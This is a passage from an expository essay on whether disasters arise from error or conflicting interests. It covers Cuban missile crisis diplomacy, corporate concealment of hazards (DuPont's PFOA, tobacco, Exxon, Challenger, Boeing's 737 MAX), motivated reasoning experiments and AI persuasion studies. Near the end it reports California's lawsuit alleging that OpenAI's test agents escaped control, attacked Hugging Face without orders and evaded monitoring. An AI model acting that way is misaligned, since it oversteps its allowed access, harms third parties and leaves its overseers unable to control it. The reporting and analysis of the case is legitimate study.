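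But correcting these mistakes would not have ended the dispute over the missiles. Morgan says Kennedy intended to bomb and invade if there was no agreement, and had told the military to be ready by 29 or 30 October. Glaeser thinks domestic pressure made an invasion more likely than not, though a few advisers might have supported a delay. Some accurate information would also have frightened ExComm. If its members had learned about the cruise missiles near Guantánamo in the middle of that day, they might have felt they had to destroy the missiles before anyone could fire them.

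### A secret bargain

The final deal was available in outline almost from the start. On the second day of the crisis, Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, sent Kennedy a private memo urging him to consider trading missile sites, according to Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022). The 15 Jupiters in Turkey were obsolete, so Kennedy could give them up at little military cost, while Khrushchev could count their removal as a success. In the bargaining model's terms, both sides preferred this deal to war.

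The main obstacle to the trade was publicity. Most of ExComm opposed it because they thought it would make the United States look unreliable to its allies. Kennedy's formal reply on 27 October therefore offered only a promise not to invade Cuba. He then told a few trusted advisers that he would give up the Jupiter missiles as well, and sent his brother to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

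According to Dobrynin's cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry (1962), Robert Kennedy said that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty over the missiles in Turkey, but that announcing their withdrawal would tear NATO apart. The Americans would need four or five months to remove them and couldn't discuss it publicly. Kennedy also said that the generals were pressing for a fight, and asked for an answer the next day. Khrushchev couldn't rule out that the talk of generals was a bargaining tactic, but the offer gave him something definite to accept.

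Private communication mattered because it let Kennedy make a concession he believed he couldn't make openly. His difficulty was mostly one of interests, since he had correctly judged that a public trade would be unpopular. Learning more about a rival's position can also lead a government to demand more in return for peace. Khrushchev added the demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey after reading a newspaper column by Walter Lippmann that suggested trading them for the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

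Because the deal was secret, Khrushchev had to trust Kennedy to keep a promise nobody else could hold him to, and Khrushchev wrote to him privately to confirm it. The secrecy also misled almost everyone else. On 28 October the Joint Chiefs warned their commanders, in a telegram signed by Vice Admiral Herbert Riley (1962), that the Soviet proposal might be "insincere" and a way to gain time. Kennedy denied the deal to two former presidents and let journalists accuse Stevenson of appeasement for suggesting a trade. No American official authoritatively admitted the deal until a conference in Moscow in January 1989. For more than 25 years, the official story was that Kennedy had stood firm and Khrushchev had backed down, which would be a dangerous lesson for anyone facing a similar crisis.

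### How historians explain the danger

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971, revised with Philip Zelikow in 1999) examines how far the crisis can be explained by treating each government as a single rational actor, and compares this with explanations based on the routines of large organisations and on bargaining between officials. In the pause in U-2 flights, for example, officials who each had sensible reasons for caution left the government unable to see the missiles arriving. This complicates the full-information test, since a government can hold the relevant fact without anyone in charge knowing it. Allison and Zelikow also gave Berlin more weight as a Soviet motive than later evidence supports.

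Martin Sherwin's *Gambling with Armageddon* (2020) places the crisis in the history of American nuclear policy since the Second World War. In an extract published by Literary Hub as *What We Still Don't Know About the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he argues that people neglected the crisis's origins because the outcome made Kennedy look so good. If two countries threaten each other with destruction for years, some confrontation becomes likely even if no leader makes an unusual mistake.

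Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly* (2021) most strongly supports the error explanation. He told Reaction, in *Contemporary lessons from the Cuban Missile Crisis*, that Kennedy never understood why Khrushchev had sent the missiles, and Khrushchev never understood why Kennedy reacted so aggressively. But Plokhy also thinks both held back because they feared nuclear war, and they were right about that danger. Radchenko and Zubok likewise describe a badly planned gamble, driven by Khrushchev's resentment of American power and his fear of losing Cuba. They attribute the peaceful outcome largely to chance.

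These readings are compatible if both causes were necessary for the crisis. Khrushchev would have had no reason to send missiles without the rivalry, and he would probably have found a safer way to protect Cuba if his judgement had been better. Error seems to explain more of the danger on 27 October than of the original dispute.

One crisis can't show how often this would be true, or even how dangerous that crisis was. Suppose one historian puts the chance of nuclear war at 10% and another at 50%. The peaceful ending was 90% likely under the lower estimate and 50% likely under the higher one, so it favours the lower estimate by less than two to one. Kennedy and Khrushchev were also willing to compromise against the advice of people around them, and other leaders might not have been.

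Historians also have better evidence about the American side than the Soviet side. Kennedy secretly recorded many of ExComm's meetings, so historians can read what his advisers said as they changed their minds. Accounts of the Soviet side depend on documents the Russian government chose to release and on what people such as Arkhipov were willing to say 35 years later.

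## Do companies that hide hazards know what they are doing?

Few companies record their meetings as Kennedy did, but courts have forced some to hand over decades of internal memos, which can show what managers knew about a danger when they decided to keep quiet about it.

### When hiding a hazard pays

Hiding a hazard is tempting when the harm falls on other people. The company keeps the extra profit *B* from carrying on, and pays a penalty *F* only if somebody discovers the harm and makes the company pay. If the chance of discovery is *p*, hiding the hazard is profitable on average when *B* > *pF*.

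Suppose a toy maker learns that its paint contains a poisonous metal. Changing the paint would cost $30 million. The company thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone will find out, in which case it would have to pay $100 million. The expected penalty is $20 million, so the company saves $10 million on average by saying nothing, even if the paint does $200 million of damage to children's health. It gains even more from silence if the penalty is delayed. If the company can earn 7% a year on its money, a $100 million penalty due in 20 years is worth about $26 million now, so keeping quiet would save money even if someone were certain to find out.

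The company could be wrong about any of these figures. If the real chance of discovery is 40% and the penalty comes at once, the expected penalty is $40 million. Hiding the hazard is then a mistake even by the company's selfish standard. So proof that managers knew about a danger is not enough to settle the full-information test. They must also have been right, or at least reasonable, about what hiding it would cost them.

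### DuPont and the water supply

DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon, the non-stick coating. Between 1951 and 2003, its plant in West Virginia released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the air, the Ohio River and unmarked landfills. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) use thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits to reconstruct why DuPont did this. In a first version, from 2017, they tested three explanations in which DuPont did not choose to profit from harming its neighbours: ignorance, bad luck and bad governance.

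The documents make it hard to believe that DuPont simply didn't know about the hazard. By the early 1960s, its chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978 a company doctor noticed raised liver enzymes in workers' blood, and in 1979 a company laboratory reported that PFOA killed dogs. By then DuPont also knew that the chemical doesn't break down and builds up in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of rats exposed to PFOA. DuPont monitored the babies of seven pregnant workers, and two of the babies had eye and nostril defects. The company moved its female workers out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the neighbours.

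In 1984 DuPont had employees quietly collect tap water from their own homes and other places near the plant, and found PFOA in it. That May, the heads of nine business units met at headquarters, in another state, with the chief toxicologist and legal and scientific staff. The company could stop using PFOA, keep using it but burn the waste, or carry on as before. The executives understood that the medical and legal departments wanted the company to stop. They carried on, and DuPont more than doubled its production.

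Shapira and Zingales estimate what each option was worth in 1984. According to the memo of the meeting, profits of $100–200 million a year were at risk. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. To estimate the penalty, they add up what DuPont later paid, which was over $1.1 billion, including about $457 million for a class action settled in the mid-2000s and $670 million for 3,500 individual lawsuits in 2017. They then discount these payments to 1984 at 9.8% a year, the return on safe government debt at the time. At that rate, the 2017 payment was worth only about $31 million when the executives met, and all the penalties together were worth about $100 million.

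| Option in 1984 | Cost to DuPont | Cost to its neighbours' health |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using PFOA | About $1.1 billion in lost profit | None from new emissions |
| Burn the waste | About $19 million | Much reduced |
| Carry on | Chance of discovery × $100 million | At least $369 million |

Burning the waste would have cost DuPont $19 million and discovery would have cost it $100 million, so carrying on was cheaper for the company if the chance of discovery was below 19%. For society as a whole, burning the waste was clearly better, because the pollution did an estimated $369 million of harm. That estimate is low because it includes only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts and leaves out all environmental damage.

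Nobody knows what chance of discovery the executives had in mind, but there are good reasons to think it was below 19%. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered reduced penalties to chemical companies that reported risks they had withheld. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years. DuPont's concealment began to come to light when a family of farmers, whose cattle had died after drinking from a creek near a landfill, found a lawyer named Robert Bilott. He usually defended chemical companies, so he knew how to search their files, and he noticed a single passing reference to PFOA among tens of thousands of documents.

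Shapira and Zingales conclude that polluting may well have been the best choice for DuPont's shareholders in 1984. Bad luck, in which DuPont expected a small penalty and was surprised by a large one, seems unlikely because company insiders in the 1980s called PFOA the "number one legal issue". Bad governance, in which managers acted against the shareholders' interests or without their superiors' knowledge, also seems unlikely. Senior executives made the decision, and most of DuPont's directors had bonuses or shares that rose with its profits.

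Shapira and Zingales's case is weakest on what the executives believed about the neighbours. The memo's author recorded a consensus that PFOA "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure". The memo left out important findings, so some of the executives may have believed this. Shapira and Zingales accept that the documents don't clearly show a conscious decision to harm anyone. The documents show that DuPont was uncertain how bad the harm would be and chose not to pay for the studies that would have shown this. DuPont was also much more careful with its workers, for whom it had set very low exposure limits, than with the neighbours. The memo contains no assurance that the neighbours' exposure was safe.

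The 19% figure also depends on which payments are counted. In 2023 DuPont and two companies that had once been part of it agreed to pay American water systems $1.185 billion over PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes PFOA. Discounted in the same way, this adds about $31 million to the penalty and lowers the threshold to about 14%. That settlement covers far more than one plant, so 14% is probably too low, but the argument holds at either figure. With perfect foresight, DuPont would have bought the incinerator, because it cost a fifth of what the company eventually paid. But given what a careful person could have known in 1984, the executives probably didn't misjudge their own interests. An AI adviser that accurately estimated the chance of discovery might have made them more comfortable with their choice.

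The managers who made the decision in the 1980s suffered few consequences either. By the time the news came out, they had died, retired or escaped mention in the press. Heavier penalties might not change this much, and Shapira and Zingales warn that such penalties could give companies a stronger reason to suppress what they know. They prefer measures that make discovery more likely, such as rewarding insiders who report pollution.

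### Tobacco and oil

DuPont said little about PFOA in public, but the tobacco companies spent decades telling customers that the danger was unproven. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found after a nine-month trial that the main American cigarette makers had conspired to deceive the public about smoking and disease, addiction, "light" cigarettes and second-hand smoke. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

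There is early evidence of what tobacco companies knew about the hazards of smoking. In February 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In January 1954, the companies published a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, telling smokers there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer. In 1963, the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote privately that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

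The deception was profitable. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, and they covered much of the cost by raising the price of cigarettes. Kessler could not make them surrender their past profits, because an appeals court had ruled in 2005 that the law the government sued under didn't allow it. The companies knew about the cancer risk before most of their customers did, so better information would not have changed their behaviour. They worked hard to cast doubt on the evidence because it would have helped smokers.

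Exxon's scientists knew less about who would suffer, but their forecasts were very good. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares every projection of global warming that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method of comparison, 63–83% of the projections were accurate. The average projected warming was 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, and the projections were at least as skilful as those of independent academic and government scientists. The company's scientists also correctly rejected a coming ice age and expected human-caused warming to first become detectable around 2000.

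Meanwhile, the company publicly exaggerated the uncertainty and criticised climate models, as Supran explains in the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023). One of its newspaper advertisements in 2000 was headed "Unsettled Science".

This is strong evidence that Exxon's managers could have known the truth, but weaker evidence that every manager who approved an advertisement believed the forecasts. The case also differs from DuPont's because the hazard wasn't a secret. Outside scientists and some of Exxon's own were publishing similar forecasts. According to Supran and colleagues, the oil industry's main trade association had known of the danger since at least the 1950s, and the coal industry since at least the 1960s. An oil company that stopped drilling on its own would have lost its profits while its competitors supplied most of the missing oil.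 Like the fishing companies with their extra boats, an oil company could have fully understood the damage and still carried on. Misleading the public about the science was a further choice, and it helped prevent laws that would have restrained every company at once.

### Challenger and the 737 MAX

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings in a joint of one booster rocket, and they failed to seal it. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA officials challenged this advice, Thiokol's managers talked privately, and the company withdrew its objection.

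In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the managers who approved the launch had mostly followed NASA's rules and believed that the shuttle was safe enough to fly. She had expected to find that they knew the danger and gambled with other people's lives. Engineers had first seen damage to an O-ring in 1981. They analysed it, concluded that the joint had enough margin, and classed the risk as acceptable. Each time a shuttle came back with a damaged ring and an unharmed crew, the damage seemed more normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

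The engineers were right about the cold but made their case badly. They looked mainly at flights with damaged rings, and because damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather, NASA saw no clear pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted the flights without damage. All four launches below 65°F had damaged rings, compared with 3 of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold launches would be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. Anyone in the discussion could have worked this out from data NASA already had, and a judgment-improving AI would very probably have done so.

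Interests also affected the decision to launch. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers gave way to please a major customer, and NASA was under pressure to keep to an ambitious schedule. But no one there stood to gain from a disaster, which grounded the shuttles for more than two and a half years. If the managers had accepted that the joint was likely to fail, they would have waited for a warmer day.

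The inquiries into Boeing's 737 MAX found that the company had misjudged a hazard and also failed to disclose evidence of it. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not properly considered how several alarms going off at once would confuse them. In its final report in 2020, a House of Representatives committee blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers, and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The committee revealed that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond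 in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic, and that Boeing had not told the FAA.

Boeing also had a reason to hide MCAS. If the FAA had required pilots to train for the new plane in a simulator, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines $1 million for each plane the airline bought. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about how MCAS worked, although a jury later acquitted the one who stood trial. So people at Boeing deliberately hid facts about the software, apparently without realising how dangerous it was. The crashes cost the company more than $20 billion, far more than it would have cost to have MCAS use a second sensor that the plane already had. The concealment seemed to be in Boeing's interest only because its engineers had misjudged the danger, and it also kept the facts from regulators who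 might have noticed the mistake.

After the first 737 MAX crash, ignorance is a weaker excuse. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the planes could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let them keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and the second crash came three months later.

Shapira and Zingales offer a reason why these disasters differ from the poisoned water. They argue that the threat to a company's reputation deters it when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not when harm is delayed, dispersed and a matter of probability. A maker that hides a known fault in a shuttle or airliner is usually harming itself, because an explosion or crash is easy to trace back to it. It is much harder to trace a cancer that appears 20 years later in one neighbour out of several thousand.

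Most developers would probably avoid an AI catastrophe they saw coming if it would be sudden, since the harm might be easy to trace to them. But a developer might still knowingly accept a small risk of one, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion is considering a release with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million. If waiting for better safeguards would cost it $1 billion in sales, a purely selfish developer with accurate beliefs would go ahead. This argument fails if the executives would themselves be among the victims, and it leaves out any conscience they have.

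### Which cases come to light

These cases overrepresent companies that knew about the danger. Lawyers look for proof that a company knew, because juries award much more money when it did. Journalists and scholars write about the damning memos that lawyers find, while cases where the managers turn out to have been unaware often settle or fail and are forgotten.

Suppose that of 100 companies with dangerous products, 20 know about the danger and hide it, while 80 haven't noticed it. Lawyers obtain and publish the files of half the first group but only 5% of the second. The public then reads about ten deliberate concealments and four honest mistakes, and concludes that about 70% of dangerous companies are hiding a known danger, when the true figure is 20%.

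There is also an opposite bias, because the most successful concealments never reach a court. DuPont hid its pollution for decades, and one of its lawyers held workshops to teach employees how to avoid leaving a paper trail about PFOA. Shapira and Zingales make no claim about how common such behaviour is. They chose DuPont because its distinguished board and good environmental reputation made it seem an unlikely offender. Disasters such as Challenger enter the record differently, because a public inquiry follows almost any spectacular accident, whoever was at fault.

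The EPA's amnesty is useful evidence because the reports came from the whole industry, without anyone having to sue. The 11,000 reports suggest that companies routinely withheld information about risks. They don't show how many of the risks were serious, or how many companies had misunderstood their duty to report. Nobody has a good estimate of the share of corporate disasters that insiders foresaw. People in an industry that looks guilty can be sincerely wrong, like the bankers who bought second homes in 2006, just before prices crashed.

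### Social media and AI companies in court

In 2026 a New Mexico jury awarded $375 million after finding that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, hid the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused young users, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. In August a judge there ordered the company to pay another $567 million and take measures to protect children. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the judge likened Meta's platforms to factories, a comparison that treats the harm to children as an externality.

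A Los Angeles jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). This finding describes indifference more than concealment. The jury awarded one young woman $6 million in a verdict against Meta and Google, which owns YouTube. The judge let the verdict stand, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports, and Meta has appealed.

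The largest payment by far was a settlement. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that in August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add stronger protections for children, which ended a trial and settled the claims of 47 states. The settlement doesn't prove those claims, because companies also settle weak claims to avoid the risk of losing. But Meta may still have had a financial incentive not to protect children properly. Its profit in 2024 alone was about $62 billion, so even a payment this large may have cost it less than years of proper protection would have. Nobody outside the company can tell, because there is no public figure for how much of its profit came from the features in question.

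California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The suit has not yet produced any findings. Nobody had ordered the agents to attack Hugging Face, so this was not misuse of an obedient AI. California is challenging OpenAI's decision to run the tests as it did, a decision that resembles DuPont's in 1984.

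The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models were dangerous, yet deliberately removed their safeguards during experiments and tested them in an environment with known kinds of weakness. Meanwhile, the state alleges, OpenAI assured the public that it kept the models under strict control. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and it blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, alleging that the company concealed serious risks of ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

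*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California was singling the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. If so, the whole industry may have underestimated its models, or every company may have felt unable to slow down, and the reply is consistent with both explanations.

In its complaint, the state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Which of the two happened matters a great deal for the full-information test. If the staff missed the signs, better monitoring could have prevented the attack, and OpenAI would have had every reason to want it. If they saw the signs and carried on because stopping would have slowed them down, the company needed a stronger reason to stop rather than a better warning. Internal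 messages from those weeks could show which it was. The state complains that OpenAI has so far handed over only public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, while OpenAI describes its dealings with the Attorney General's office as constructive.

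## Can a person's interests cause their errors?

Ignoring a warning can be hard to distinguish from missing it, because people can miss a sign when noticing it would be inconvenient. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on releasing a product by Friday may see a worrying test result, remember that the last one was a false alarm, decide that this test was badly designed, and sincerely believe that the product is safe.

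### How motivated reasoning works

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) argues that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade an impartial observer, and adopt it only if they can find enough support. Their preference biases how they build the case, and they usually don't notice.

A person's interests can bias what they remember. In one experiment that Kunda describes, researchers led some students to think that introverts do better academically and others that extraverts do. Students who had come to see introversion as desirable recalled more occasions when they had been introverted, and recalled them faster. But in a similar study, people who were already extraverts still rated themselves as more extraverted than introverts did, whatever they had been told.

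People also examine unwelcome evidence more harshly. Kunda had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Heavy and light consumers did not differ among the men, who had nothing to fear from the article, or among the women when the article described the risks as mild. These results suggest that the difference did not come simply from what heavy and light consumers already believed about caffeine.

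In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Both groups found more fault with the study they disagreed with, and they ended up further apart. But Kunda points out that the researchers had given the participants criticisms of each study. After reading a single study, and before seeing any criticisms, people on both sides had moved towards its conclusion. An obedient AI can list criticisms of any study in seconds, so it could make unwelcome evidence much easier to dismiss.

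Motivated reasoning makes the full-information test harder to use. Suppose the seller of the car with failing brakes hears a squeal, blames it on damp weather and sells the car without mentioning it. The sale may rightly count as an error under the test, but the test doesn't show how hard it would be to convince the seller that the brakes are failing. A mechanic's report would be enough to correct an ordinary mistake, but a seller who needs the money may dismiss the report as an attempt to get repair work.

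The direction of people's mistakes is one clue to whether their interests caused them. Ordinary errors should fall on both sides of the truth, while motivated errors should tend to benefit the person making them. Experimenters can test this by randomly assigning people's interests.

### What counts as a fair settlement

In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues used a lawsuit based on a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after an accident. Two participants, one on each side, read the same 27 pages of testimony, and both knew they had the same material. Each guessed what the judge had awarded, with a small bonus for a guess within $5,000 (Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, with legal fees increasing every five minutes. If they failed to agree, the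 judge's award of $30,560 applied.

Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, and others only after reading it and making their guesses. In the first group 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% in the second. It seems easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise a fair estimate afterwards. Kunda reports a similar result from Philip Tetlock's research, in which telling people they would have to justify their judgments reduced bias only if they heard this before seeing the evidence.

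A later replication, Hippel and Hoeppner's *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019), again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles from the start, but the effect was much smaller. Hippel and Hoeppner consider the replication successful, although their Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect.

In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff then tried to remove the bias. They used the same lawsuit with 49 pairs of business students, whose results counted towards their course grades. Before negotiating, half the participants read that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then listed the weaknesses in theirs.

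| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two sides' guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Without the list, the plaintiff predicted a higher award than the defendant in the vast majority of pairs. With the list, the differences between their predictions were spread fairly evenly around zero, as one would expect from ordinary errors.

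When two sides disagree about the likely outcome, there may be no deal that both prefer, as in the bargaining model of war. Every five minutes without a settlement cost a pair $10,000 in fees, so with ten minutes left they could save at most $20,000 by settling. If the plaintiff's estimate of the judge's award was still $40,000 higher than the defendant's, no payment would have seemed worthwhile to both.

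The experiment is encouraging for judgment-improving AI, since an assistant could easily ask for such a list. But the effect may be overstated, because there were only 49 pairs and the instructions hinted at what the researchers wanted. Just warning people about the bias doesn't seem to help. In an earlier study, Babcock and colleagues found that a warning changed neither people's guesses nor how often they settled. People expected the other side to be biased but thought they themselves were immune. The NATO officials who read about overconfidence did improve a little, perhaps because they had no stake in the answers.

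Professionals show this bias too. In research summarised by Spamann (2024), practising lawyers' predictions about their own cases were biased in favour of their side, although lawyers may also choose to represent causes they already believe in. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) found self-serving views of fairness in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Autor notes that the two sides may have expressed some of these views for tactical reasons.

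### Choosing not to know

The litigants had to read the evidence, but people can often avoid it in ordinary life. Wilful ignorance means avoiding information about how one's actions affect others. DuPont did this when it chose not to pay for studies of its neighbours' health.

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) tested this by giving participants a choice. They could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. When the payments were visible, 74% chose the equal split.

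In another version, participants still saw that they would get $6 or $5, but not what the stranger would get. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case taking $6 was better for both. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but about 44% didn't. When the payments were the original ones, only 38% chose the equal split.

These percentages come from small groups, with 19 people in the first version and 32 in the second. But Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result with a double-blind design. In a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, found that 40% of people avoided information they could easily have had. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information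 than when everyone received it.

Some of those people may just not have been paying attention. But people who chose to find out were more generous than people who received the information automatically, which suggests that those who cared about the stranger looked for the information. Vu and colleagues conclude that some participants wanted an excuse to be selfish while still thinking well of themselves.

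Under the full-information test, a participant who takes $6 without looking, but would have shared if shown the payments, has made an error. This result is odd because nobody misled the participant, who could have seen the payments with one click. An interest in keeping the extra dollar helped cause the ignorance. More information would still have changed the decision, provided that someone else chose to supply it.

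### Does reasoning ability help?

The law professor Kahan, in *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, says that motives can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. If so, reasoning well may not protect people from self-deception, as it should if lazy thinking were the cause.

For *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a short test of numerical ability and a table of results from an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream looks effective at first because 223 is the biggest number in the table. People who scored well on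 the numerical test were more likely to interpret the results correctly.

Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether banning concealed handguns had reduced crime. They were more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 among the most numerate. The more numerate participants seem to have done the harder calculation mainly when they disliked the answer that their first impression suggested.

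Later studies cast doubt on this finding, which would otherwise suggest that using AI to improve reasoning might make partisans more biased. In a preregistered replication, Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) did not find that more numerate people were more biased. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. It seems safer to conclude that ability doesn't reliably protect people from motivated reasoning than that it makes the problem worse.

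### How denial spreads

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* points out that people find it easier to keep a biased belief when everyone around them shares it. Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) offers an explanation, using a model in which a person who hears bad news can accept it or put it out of mind. Denial makes the present more pleasant, because people enjoy looking forward to success and dread failure, but it leads to bad decisions. Whether denial is worthwhile depends on what everyone else does, even if people don't copy each other or assume that the majority must know something.

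Suppose a team is developing a risky product. At first there is a 90% chance that the product is sound, in which case each member will gain 10 if everyone keeps working on it. If it is flawed, each will lose 10, 2 from their own work and 8 from their colleagues'. Continuing also takes effort, which each person counts as a loss of 1. Each person also feels hope or dread about the outcome, which counts for a quarter of what they expect to gain or lose. Everyone then sees a warning that the product is flawed.

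| A team member's payoff after the warning | Colleagues stop | Colleagues carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the warning and stops | 0 | −10 |
| Denies it and carries on | −0.5 | −9 |

If the colleagues stop, someone who accepts the warning and stops too loses nothing. Someone in denial loses 3 from their own wasted work and gains only 2.5 from hope, so accepting the warning is better.

If the colleagues carry on, a realist foresees a loss of 8 and suffers dread equivalent to another 2, for a total of −10. Denial still adds 3 to the real loss, bringing it to 11, but it replaces the dread with hope worth 2, for a total of −9. (The hope is worth 2 rather than 2.5 because people who always dismiss warnings can't fully trust their own optimism.) Denial is now better than realism because the colleagues have made the truth so much worse.

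Each member therefore does best by doing what the others do, whether that is facing the facts or denying them, although everyone is better off when the whole team is realistic. This is a stag hunt in which people choose what to believe. Denial spreads only when it harms others. If colleagues' optimism were useful even after bad news, as it often is in a sports team, it would make the truth easier to bear and so weaken each person's reason for denial.

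The members of this team all want the same thing, so the disaster comes from error rather than a conflict of interests. But repeating the warning might achieve nothing, because everyone has already seen it. Who accepts the warning would matter more. Bénabou shows that when a manager's mistakes hurt the workers much more than the workers' mistakes hurt the manager, realism and denial both spread from the top down. An adviser may therefore change many more minds by persuading the head of a laboratory than by persuading a junior engineer, who may only end up miserable.

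The model also explains why groups silence people who bring bad news, even when the group would have been better off protecting them. Once people have committed to a project, hearing the truth may only spoil their mood. Bénabou therefore recommends setting up protections for whistleblowers and dissenters in advance.

This is a mathematical argument, and Bénabou acknowledges that no formal study had yet measured motivated thinking across a whole firm or market. He relies on case studies and on the bankers who bought homes near the peak of the housing boom. The evidence about individuals is better. In an experiment by David Eil and Justin Rao, people who learned how they ranked on an intelligence test adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news and about the right amount after good news. Some paid to avoid learning their exact score. Neither happened when the ranks were random and reflected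 nothing about the person.

### Can an AI change the mind of someone who doesn't want to know?

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. Belief barely changed in a comparison group that chatted with the AI about something unrelated.

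In a follow-up, *Just the facts* (2025), Costello and colleagues varied the AI's instructions and found that it stopped being persuasive when it could not use facts and evidence. This counts against a common assumption among psychologists, that conspiracy beliefs serve emotional needs and so don't respond to facts. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked about equally well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. Both results fit Kunda's view that people accept an unwelcome conclusion when they can't find a reason to reject it. Unlike a leaflet, an AI can answer each person's particular reasons.

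The same ability can also promote conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue either for or against theories that people were unsure about. The model was about as effective at increasing belief as at reducing it. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies.

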